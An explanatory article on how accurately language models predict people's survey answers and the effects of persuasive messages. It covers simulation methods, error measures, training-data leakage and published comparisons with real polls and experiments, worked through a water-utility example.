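# How accurately language models predict how real people will react to a message

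## How a prediction is made and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. In the early 2020s social scientists began using these models to predict how people would answer a survey question, how far an argument would shift their opinion, or what they would choose in an experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal to cost and scale. Recruiting people takes money and time, while a model produces answers almost at once.

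Suppose staff at a city's water utility have drafted a notice announcing a higher charge and want to know how residents will react. They might ask whether most residents will accept the charge, whether the paragraph explaining it will win anybody over, and how one customer who has complained twice this year will respond. Each question calls for a different prediction, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

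### Ways of asking

The shortest method is a direct forecast. The utility gives the model the text of the notice and a description of the recipients, then asks by how many percentage points the notice will change support for the charge. The model returns a number and, if requested, a range around it. Vivalt (2026) used this method in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, giving several models the plans that economists had filed in public registries before running their studies. Each request asked about one effect, such as how much a set of pricing changes would alter the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The models had no web access. They returned an expected effect with percentiles around it, and repeating the same request gave nearly the same numbers (the two runs correlated at 0.97 on average).

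To use simulated respondents, the utility writes a persona prompt, a short description such as "woman, 58, homeowner, votes Republican, lives in Ohio", adds the notice and a survey question, and instructs the model to answer as that person would. A few hundred of these simulated respondents make up a silicon sample. To estimate the notice's effect, the utility puts the same question to the same personas without the notice and subtracts that average answer from the average with the notice. The utility never asks the model for the effect itself, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to consider how large such effects usually are, which may be one reason the predicted sizes are so often wrong.

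*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two ways for simulated respondents, or personas, to answer a question. Each persona can pick a single option, and the researcher counts the picks, or it can state percentages (30% for A, 70% for B), and the researcher averages them. The choice of format affects how varied the sample looks. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes tests by Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford, who also measured the probability a model assigns to each option before it answers. Those probabilities matched the spread of human answers poorly. The match improved when the researchers asked the model to write out the likely distribution, or to simulate 30 people's answers at once.

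A digital twin replaces the invented or generic description with one real person's record. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, which produced a transcript of about 6,500 words, and then filled in long questionnaires. The researchers put this material into the prompt, held back the answers they wanted to predict, and had Claude Opus 5.5 answer in the participant's place. Each answer is a prediction for that particular person. To collect these records, the researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

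Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. Researchers train an existing model further on people's answers from earlier studies. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Users still give the finished model a person, a text and a question, and get an answer back. The training data affects how well test scores apply to new messages. Park and colleagues fine-tuned one model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was then tested on. A utility with a new notice has no such answers, so it couldn't expect predictions as accurate as those in that kind of test.

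The available data limit which predictions are possible. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) distinguishes population-level from individual-level predictions. Personas that aren't based on specific people support only statements about the group, and a prediction for an individual requires some link between the simulated person and the real one. A generic simulated sample of Ohio homeowners is therefore of little help in predicting how a particular customer who has complained twice will react.

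### Randomized experiments and treatment effects

To check a prediction about a message's influence, researchers need to know its actual influence, and the standard way to find that out is a randomized experiment. They divide people into two groups by lot. One group, the treatment group, reads the message. The other, the control group, reads nothing or something unrelated. Both then answer the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages:

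treatment effect = average with the message − average without it

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the message. Without a control group, the utility might find that 52% of readers accept the new charge but couldn't tell whether the notice had any effect, since 50% or 55% might have accepted it without the notice.

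Researchers report effects in points on the original scale or in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically are from the average, and dividing by it makes effects on different scales comparable. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.10 SD is 2.5 points. Single messages often have effects about that small.

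The human result is also an estimate. Another thousand people drawn in the same way would give a somewhat different average, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. Some of the gap between a prediction and an experiment's result therefore comes from sampling noise in the experiment. In Vivalt's data, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.0236 on the 538 recent questions that came with standard errors. Vivalt then subtracted the part expected from the experiments' sampling noise, nearly two-fifths of the total, which left 0.0145.

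### Measuring the error in a predicted effect

Papers report correlation more often than any other measure. It ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together along a straight line. If the correlation is 1, the predictions rank every message correctly and space them in the right proportions, but every prediction can still be wrong, because multiplying all predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation.

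Mean absolute error is a simpler measure. It is the average gap between predictions and outcomes, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. It is in the same units as the outcome, so a reader can compare it with the size of the effects.

An invented example shows how far the two can part. Three versions of the utility's notice have true effects of 1, 2 and 4 points. A model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is exactly 1, yet every effect is doubled, and the mean absolute error is

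(1 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.33 points.

The model's mean absolute error is as large as the average true effect. A forecast of zero for all three notices would also have missed by 1, 2 and 4 points, giving it the same mean absolute error. The model's predictions correctly identify the best of the three notices, but they are no closer than the zeros to the true effects, which the utility needs to know to decide whether that notice is worth the postage.

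Researchers can detect this fault with the calibration slope. They plot the true effects against the predicted ones and fit a straight line, whose slope is the change in true effect for each additional point of predicted effect. In the example, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the differences between predictions are too large. Some researchers plot the predicted effects against the true ones instead, which gives a slope of 2 for the same predictions, so it helps to check the axes. Predictions with a slope of 1 can still all be too high or too low by the same amount. For example, predictions of 4, 5 and 7 for those notices have a correlation and a slope of 1, but each is 3 points too high.

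Real predictions resemble the invented ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated an experiment in which people had read news-style texts on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, with 400 simulated respondents per text. When a Qwen-family model answered as personas built from demographic facts, the pattern of effects across texts and questions correlated at 0.85 with the human pattern. But the average effect of a text on opinions about its own topic was 0.10 SD among people and 0.64 SD in the simulation, an effect inflation that the correlation does not measure.

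If a model overstates effects by a consistent factor, multiplying each prediction by the measured slope corrects the inflation. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) applied this correction to predictions by GPT-4, a model from 2023, in an archive of 70 survey experiments, using a slope estimated on the other studies. The correction raised the predictions' advantage in squared error over a forecast of zero from 10% to 66%. But the slope has to come from human experiments that resemble the new case. Direct forecasts by recent models may need less correction. Vivalt found slopes of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra.

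Every such comparison should include a forecast of zero, because most messages do little and "no effect" is a good guess. On studies released from May 2026 on, Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect of the other studies. Astra therefore roughly halved the error of always predicting zero, which is a real gain but a more modest one than its median miss of 0.053 SD alone suggests.

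Shao and colleagues show what happens when a test leaves this baseline out. A common test declares a simulation equivalent to the human result if the two effects differ by less than a chosen margin, with allowance for sampling error. A forecast of zero passes the same test whenever

|human effect| + 1.645 × its standard error < margin,

and anyone can work that out before running a single simulation. In two experiments on climate opinion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed for three measures of what people intended to do. The zero forecast would have passed on all three. On people's beliefs about what others think, where the experiments had moved real participants by 0.351 SD, the simulated participants moved by 0.065 SD. Here the model erred towards too small an effect, and the three passes gave no warning of it.

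When forecasts come with a range, researchers can also check how often the actual result falls inside it. Vivalt asked six models for ranges that should contain 80% of results. The ranges from five of the models contained between 75% and 83% of results, while those from GPT-5.1, the oldest, contained 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to miss by more, so the width of a range helps show which forecasts are less reliable.

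### Agreement with individual people

Predictions about individuals usually concern a choice among options, so the natural score is accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the answers are split. If 80 of 100 customers would accept a new charge, a model that predicts "accept" for everybody is right 80% of the time without identifying which customers would refuse.

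Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often the model and the people use each option:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model that always says "accept" has an observed agreement of 0.80 and a chance agreement of 0.80, so its kappa is 0. A second model predicts 80 acceptances and 20 refusals and is right about 84 of the 100 customers. Its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The second model is only four percentage points more accurate, but unlike the first, it can distinguish between customers who will accept and those who will refuse.

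Park and colleagues report accuracy rather than kappa, but they also give baselines to compare it with. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, random guessing would score 35%, and giving every participant the sample's most common answer would score 59.3%. Simulated respondents with only demographic descriptions scored 60.4%, barely more than the second baseline. Twins built from both interviews and surveys scored 72.8%.

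An accuracy of 72.8% should be judged against how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. When Park and colleagues questioned the same participants again two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched. A model that predicts someone's first answers can hardly be expected to do much better than the person's own second attempt. Always guessing the most common answer was 59.3% accurate. Demographic personas covered about a twentieth of the distance between that baseline and the retest figure, and the full twins, at 72.8%, covered two-thirds.

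Many papers instead divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure. The twins score 92% on this measure. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparable 88% for another set of digital twins, which Toubia and colleagues built in 2025. In Park and colleagues' data, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the same scale without using any information about the individual, so these percentages are easy to misread as close to perfect.

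No method can predict people well where they are inconsistent. Jessica Hullman calls this limit the noise ceiling in her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, and notes that it is low in fields such as psychology. A mediocre score may therefore be due as much to people's inconsistency as to the model, and the only way to measure how much is to retest the people.

The human benchmark for predicting treatment effects is usually a panel of experts who forecast the result before seeing it. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.87, GPT-4's at 0.89 and the older GPT-3.5's at 0.07. Both models are now several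 generations old, and the comparison covers only one study. The correlations show that GPT-4 ordered the effects as well as the experts did, but not whether either predicted their size correctly. Matching experts is a useful standard for someone who would otherwise ask an expert, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy because the experts may all be wrong.

Close agreement with a group's overall results is little evidence that the individual predictions are right. If half the customers would say yes and half no, a silicon sample that reversed every answer would still give 50% yes. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results. Given a persona, a text and an experimental condition, the models reproduced several patterns in how groups of people revise their beliefs, but the study did not evaluate whether any individual response was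 right.

### Levels and effects

A second invented example illustrates a different confusion. Residents rate the fairness of the water charge on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating is 50 among those who have not seen the notice and 52 among those who have, so the true effect of the notice is 2 points. Two models simulate both groups.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
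| Real people | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Model A | 49 | 55 | 6 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 2 |

Model A's averages are off by 1 and 3 points, and someone who compared simulated and real answers group by group would probably be satisfied, but its predicted effect is three times the real one. Model B overestimates how content residents are by 10 points in each group. Because the error is the same in both groups, it cancels out, and the predicted effect is exactly right.

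The arithmetic behind this is short. A simulated average equals the true average plus an error, and the effect is a difference between two averages, so

simulated effect = true effect + (error with the message − error without it).

The error in a predicted effect is the difference between the model's errors for the two groups, so an error common to both cancels. Because messages have small effects, a difference of only a few points can exceed the effect itself. Model A's errors are +3 and −1, so its predicted effect is off by 4 points, twice the actual effect.

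Which model is better depends on the question. A utility that wants to know how residents will feel after reading the notice should prefer Model A, whose prediction of 55 is much closer to 52 than Model B's 62. For deciding whether to include the explanatory paragraph, Model B is better because it gives the right answer, while Model A greatly overestimates the paragraph's effect. Li and Ji (2026) make this general point in their title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, where "statistical realism" means the resemblance between simulated and real answers.

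Even when a model gets most single answers right, estimates based on those answers can be wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled items with 90% accuracy and the researchers then used those labels in an ordinary statistical analysis. The resulting estimate was off by roughly 30%, because the errors fell more often on one side of the comparison than on the other. The intervals around the estimate should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only about 40% of the time. Statistical methods that combine the simulated answers with a human sample can correct for this, but they still require asking some people.

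### Leakage

All these measures assume that the model is predicting a result rather than recalling it. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include the published study whose result a researcher is asking for. This problem is called leakage. A model trained on the answer can score well without being able to predict anything, and its score will mislead anyone who relies on it for a new case. The utility's notice is a new case because nobody has published residents' reactions to it.

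Researchers can test for leakage by asking a model to complete a text from its first half. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right for 91.2% of the House bills and 92.5% of the Senate bills. Only 7.4% and 6.0% of them passed, so always answering "failed" would have been slightly more accurate, and these scores don't establish whether there was leakage. But when given the first half of each description, GPT-4o reproduced the rest word for word for 344 bills, which is hard to explain unless the text was in its training data.

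Instructing the model to disregard everything after the bill's introduction did not solve the problem, since it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. In a similar test with financial headlines, the instruction increased the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. A model that fails the completion test may still have benefited from training on the text.

A model can also recognize a study without recalling its result, so good tests check for each separately. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized one of their climate experiments in 20 out of 20 attempts, but did not reproduce the published opinion figure that the experiment depended on when asked for it directly.

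A stronger safeguard is to test a model only on results released after its training cutoff, the published date after which its training text stops, because that text cannot have included them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a drop in scores after the cutoff is not reliable evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasts of world events, using only questions whose answers emerged after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, although they could not have memorized any of the answers. This happens because a model's information is more relevant to the months close to its cutoff and becomes outdated after that.

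Zhang and Stadie propose two ways around this problem, both of which use outside information. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, on the reasoning that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorized answers stop at once. The second is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. They also show why even a small leak is enough to distort a score. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway from the guess the model would otherwise have made to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter. This is three-quarters of the reduction in squared error that would come from knowing the answer outright.

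Newer models are harder to test. Miller reports the view of Luke Hewitt, a researcher at Stanford, that their training data include more recent studies and that some of them search the web while answering, so evaluators may need an archive of studies that have never been online. To address this, Vivalt turned off web access and used only papers whose results first became public after a model's cutoff. Vivalt excluded more papers after searching for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports, and also asked the models to report any results they could recall. They reported results for some papers that the searches had already excluded, but none for the remaining papers. Finally, Vivalt discarded the papers each model had forecast most accurately, up to half the sample, on the assumption that any leakage would be concentrated among them. The forecasts for the rest still had a smaller error than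 a guess at the average effect of the other studies.

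## Predicting survey answers

Much of the early work on silicon samples dealt with elections, because long-running academic surveys had both descriptions of people and their real answers to check predictions against. The best-known early study is *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, predict how each had voted. The predictions matched the real votes 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). But the descriptions included party and ideology, and Americans who identify with a party mostly vote for it, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on questions where answers depend less on party. Verasight also cites later work in which simulated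 answers varied far less than real ones, and in which the same prompt gave different results over three months.

### Building a simulated poll

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how to make a simulated poll. It comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would gain if simulated ones failed. The company's researchers tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each simulated respondent combined a real person's census record with estimated opinions, so it was not a twin of a particular survey participant, despite the paper's title. The procedure had five steps.

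1. The researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey. Each simulated respondent took over a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence.
2. They added facts about the local area: its median income, its racial make-up and its vote in the 2020 presidential election.
3. The census doesn't ask about politics, so they estimated it. From about 15,000 Verasight interviews they worked out how party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits vary with demographics and location, and gave each simulated respondent values to match.
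4. They presented each profile to GPT-5.4 as the record of an earlier interview and put 16 questions to it. The model had to reason from party and ideology through to the person's other traits, then give a probability for every answer option.
5. They weighted the results, which means counting some simulated respondents more than others until the sample matched the census on demographics and Verasight's interviews on politics.

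The researchers also told GPT-5.4 in the prompt that people say "don't know" 2–5% of the time on presidential approval and 18–35% of the time on obscure policy questions. This corrected a known problem, since an earlier Verasight simulation had produced almost no undecided respondents. But it also means that some of the realism in the results came from the researchers' knowledge of surveys.

In one variant the researchers added a direct forecast. They asked the model to research each question and estimate the national result, then moved the simulated respondents halfway towards that estimate. Moving everybody by the same number of percentage points could push some probabilities above 100%, so they used the logit, a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends:

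logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They added one constant to every respondent's logit and converted the results back into probabilities. With a constant of −0.2, a respondent who had a 50% chance of approving drops to 45%, while one at 95% drops only to 94%. The adjustment therefore has the most effect on respondents whose probability of approving was near 50%.

Researchers score a simulated poll by comparing its percentages with a real poll's, option by option. Suppose 46% of the water utility's customers support the new charge, 40% oppose it and 14% don't know, while the simulation gives 52%, 43% and 5%. The gaps are 6, 3 and 9 points, so the mean absolute error for the question is 6 points.

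Morris and colleagues measured the sampling noise in a real poll by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people at random from their own interviews and recording how much the results varied. For an answer that half the public gives, chance alone shifts the result of a simple random poll of that size by about 1.3 points on average, so nobody should expect a simulation to come closer than that.

### The Pew Research Center's test

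On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The questions covered general opinion, topical issues and factual knowledge. Pew found that the simulated surveys did a poor job of estimating public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

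One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. They also made some answers look nearly universal when real opinion was more divided.

Both distortions can arise in the same way. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 40% of renters oppose a charge, and the two groups are equally large. If the model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their group, all the homeowners will oppose the charge and none of the renters will. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 100, and the disagreement within each group disappears. Yet total opposition is 50%, only 5 points below the true 55%. Actual models are less crude, but the example shows why a roughly correct national figure doesn't guarantee correct figures for the groups within it.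 A utility that relied on such a simulation might write a separate, apologetic notice for homeowners and send renters nothing, although 40% of renters also object.

Pew also has a stake in the matter, though a different one from Verasight's, because its reputation depends on the value of interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writes that real people answer Pew's surveys and that the organization does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Academic work without a polling business behind it points the same way. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey. They found substantial differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

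### Accuracy by question

Verasight's results show how much the error depends on the question. The table gives GPT-5.4's error on 11 of the 16 questions in Morris and colleagues' 2026 test.

| Question | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Donald Trump's performance as president? | 2.1 |
| Should high-skill immigration be easier? | 4.1 |
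| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 4.6 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should the US adopt single-payer health care? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should the US deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| Would you consider a new party's candidate for Congress? | 10.1 |
| Which trade-off between taxes, spending and the deficit do you prefer? | 11.0 |
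| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. On the first two, the simulation was nearly as accurate as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have been. A simulation is least needed for these questions, since pollsters frequently publish new figures on both. A simulated approval rating should be more accurate than last month's published one, just as a predicted effect should be more accurate than a forecast of zero, and an error of 2.1 points doesn't establish that it would be.

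The benchmark consists of Verasight's interviews, so the errors measure distance from one company's panel and not from the whole public. The same interviews supplied the political profiles and some of the weights, which, if anything, should have helped the simulation.

Predictions have been less accurate on other subjects. Morris and colleagues report another test, in which Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 people answering 52 questions on health care, education, technology, politics and other topics. The mean absolute error was 14.5 points, more than twice the error for the mostly political poll. This test used a simpler method and an older model, so the subject can't account for all of the difference. The model did so badly on questions where people could tick several answers that the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate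 Survey Data Across Topics?* highlights options that more than 5% of people ticked but the model almost never did. For a utility, such an option might be a complaint that a few thousand customers are about to make.

### Why a larger simulated sample doesn't help

A pollster who wants a more precise result interviews more people. Simulated respondents cost little, so it is tempting to do the same with them. But Morris and colleagues raised the number from 500 to 5,000, and the average error went only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The reason is visible if the simulated result is split into parts:

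simulated percentage = true percentage + model error + chance error

Simulating more respondents reduces only the chance error, which shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten times as many respondents cut it to about a third. The model error stays the same because it comes from wrong patterns in how the model answers for such people, and every additional respondent repeats them. A vendor's promise of a million simulated consumers is therefore no evidence of accuracy. The usual margins of error aren't either, because they measure only chance error and would be narrow for a sample that large even if the model were wrong.

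Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, started from descriptions of 1,500 real survey participants and added each person's voting record, then their opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also moved from a GPT-4o model to GPT-5 and told it to reason step by step. Of the four versions they tested, a different one was most accurate on each of three questions. The version that came within one point of the real figure on voting for Congress was the worst of the four on Trump's approval, and even with GPT-5 and the fullest profiles, the simulation missed opinion on immigration by 11.3 points. These results are evidence against tuning a method on a question with a known answer and then trusting it on others.

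Reasoning worked better in the 2026 test, where the average error fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points when GPT-5.4 worked through each person's profile before answering. The direct forecast of the national result also helped, especially on recent events. Combining GPT with Claude, Anthropic's model, left the overall error essentially unchanged, which suggests the two make similar mistakes. Putting current news into each respondent's prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated answers converged on the national picture as if it were an instruction.

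Some of the remaining error comes from the estimated political profiles rather than the language model. Morris and colleagues found that these profiles missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points, and they attribute the other 3 points or so to the model's answers. This division is rough, since errors from two sources can cancel as well as add up. Still, a company with good customer records could avoid part of the error.

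### Groups inside the total

A model can estimate overall opinion fairly well while predicting individuals and subgroups badly. In an early Verasight test, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came within about 4 points of Trump's actual approval rating, but it wrongly predicted approval for around 20% of the people who disapproved of him. Errors averaged roughly 15 points among Hispanic and Black respondents and reached 30 points in small subgroups.

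With GPT-5.4 and the fuller profiles, most errors for racial and age groups fell to the high single digits. Errors were larger for political groups, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulation made both Republicans and Democrats too moderate.

This is the opposite of the exaggerated differences that Pew found, and the design of the simulation probably matters. Verasight asked for probabilities, which allow for uncertainty in each simulated person's answer, whereas a forced choice does not. Verasight also estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could have produced more Democrats with conservative views, or more Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, than really exist. Either feature would reduce the differences between parties. Users need to compare simulated answers with real answers from the same groups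 before correcting group differences, because the simulated differences can be too large or too small.

### A more favourable result

A study by researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) was more encouraging. It found that the simulated results fell within the range of results from conventional survey panels, the standing groups of people whom research companies pay to answer questions. Electric Twin, which supported the study, sells simulated audiences, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Verasight's.

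How easy this test is to pass depends heavily on how wide that range is. Panels recruit their members differently, and their results can differ by more than chance would explain. If four panels found support for the utility's new charge at 41%, 45%, 48% and 52%, a simulation that gave 43% would be inside the range. A utility that would otherwise have bought a single panel survey would have some reason to be satisfied with that result. But if true support were 50%, the simulation would be 7 points out. Adding a fifth panel may widen the range and make the test easier to pass, but it can't narrow the range.

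Verasight's standard is stricter because it allows only for chance variation within one panel. The same simulated result could fail that standard and pass the comparison across panels, so the LSE and Verasight findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The comparison across panels is more relevant to someone choosing between a simulation and one inexpensive survey. It is less useful to someone who needs to know whether support is above half, since the panels in this example differ on that.

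### Simulated election polls

Elections avoid the problem of disagreement between panels, because officials eventually count the votes. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists now from forecasting a quantity that will exist later. He argues that the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is vague, while the number of ballots cast for that candidate is definite. Forecasting the ballot count doesn't require interviewing voters, and any model is acceptable if it predicts well. Recht is still puzzled that anyone thinks silicon samples are a good idea.

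Verasight used simulated voters to forecast 14 competitive US Senate races in the November 2026 election. For each state, its researchers drew 1,000 voters from a population model that they had matched to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how each simulated voter would vote. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the results could not have been in the model's training data. They compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same date.

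| | Simulated voters (GPT-6-sol) | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is in points, like the margin. The margin is the gap between the two candidates' shares, so moving one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other changes it by 2 points. An error of 8.3 points in the margin therefore corresponds to about 4 points in each candidate's share, which is the better number to compare with the errors for opinion questions.

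The simulated voters did worse than the polls on every line of the table, though not by much. Both leaned too Republican, and the simulated voters' stronger lean accounts for about two-thirds of their extra squared error. Without the average lean, the errors would be about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. The polls called only one more winner correctly, and 14 contests in one year is a small sample, especially since errors in different states tend to go in the same direction. The returns were also preliminary. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that simulated voters can beat polls, but it is weak evidence about how far behind they are.

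The simulation relied on Pew's figures to get the balance of parties right, so it was not fully independent of human surveys. It did worse when it had less information. Compared with the subgroup estimates of the CNN Voter Poll, the simulated voters got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The errors were largest for young people, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024.

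### Familiar questions and new ones

Presidential approval is easy to simulate for two reasons. Pollsters have published thousands of results that a model may have been trained on. Party, ideology and past vote also together account for over 95% of the variation in people's answers, according to Morris and colleagues, so a simulation needs little other information about a person.

The second reason seems to matter at least as much as the first. The military operation in Iran was a recent event, yet GPT-5.4 missed opinion on it by only 4.6 points, probably because respondents were judging a decision by Trump. Statehood for Washington, D.C. is a much older proposal, but the error was 8.8 points. The model did worst on how much people had heard about the strike in Venezuela, which depends on whether they follow the news and has little to do with their party. The pattern has exceptions. The simulation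 missed by 9.2 points on deportation, a prominent and partisan issue, so users can't tell which questions the model will predict accurately just by whether they sound political.

Real people's opinions on different issues are also less closely correlated than simulated people's. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with Americans' answers to 52 questions in the 2024 General Social Survey. By one of their measures, a single underlying dimension, such as left against right, accounted for more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones. Simulated samples therefore contain too few people with ordinary mixes of views, such as wanting lower taxes, a pathway to legal status for immigrants and stricter gun laws. This does little harm when answers follow party lines, but it matters when people have to combine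 several considerations or have never thought about the subject.

Verasight's early test with GPT-4o-mini included a question of that kind, on whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The simulation put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both positions and left almost nobody undecided. GPT-5.4 reproduces indecision better when the prompt includes the expected level, but for a new question someone has to find out that level first.

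The water utility's notice has most of the features that make prediction hard. No pollster has asked its customers about this charge, and their party doesn't predict well whether they will accept it. Many won't have an opinion until the notice arrives, and their opinion may then depend on a burst main last winter or a neighbour's bill. The closest comparisons in Verasight's test are the questions about budget trade-offs and a new party's candidate, which had errors of 10 to 11 points per answer option. With errors that large, a forecast that 55% of customers will accept the charge can't show whether a majority will. The utility would learn more about the method's reliability by testing it on questions from its own past customer surveys, with the results withheld, than from any published score for presidential approval.

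## Predicting the average effect of a persuasive message

The water utility may care more about how many additional customers will accept the new charge after reading the explanatory paragraph than about how many already accept it. A 10-point error in simulated support does not change the estimated effect of the paragraph if the error is the same with and without it. Models may therefore still be able to predict persuasion even though they simulate polls poorly. Researchers test this by comparing models' predictions with the results of randomized experiments.

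Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a large test of this kind, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, in *Nature* in July 2026. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran each experiment had preregistered it, filing their plans before they collected the data, which left them less freedom to report only the comparisons that turned out well.

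### From simulated answers to predicted effects

The main model was GPT-4, from 2023, which Ashokkumar and colleagues used to simulate respondents rather than to forecast effects directly. For each group in each experiment, they gave it descriptions of people from a sample that resembled the American population, the material the group had seen and the survey question, and had it estimate each person's answer. They calculated each message's predicted effect by subtracting the control group's average simulated answer from the average for the group shown the message.

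An experiment with a control group and three messages yields three predicted effects, and the researchers pair each one with the effect measured on real people. The main result is the correlation between predicted and measured effects across all pairs. Adding participants makes the measured effects more precise but doesn't add pairs. Pairs from the same experiment also aren't fully independent, because they share a control group. If that group happens to give low answers, every message in the experiment will look more effective than it is.

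GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint of an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 and covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The archive changed before publication, so 0.85 is only a rough guide to the correlation in the published version.

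Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high for those not yet published or posted online by then, so GPT-4 recalling the results can't explain the main finding. In the preprint, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, higher than for the whole archive, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 predicted unfamiliar studies better, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

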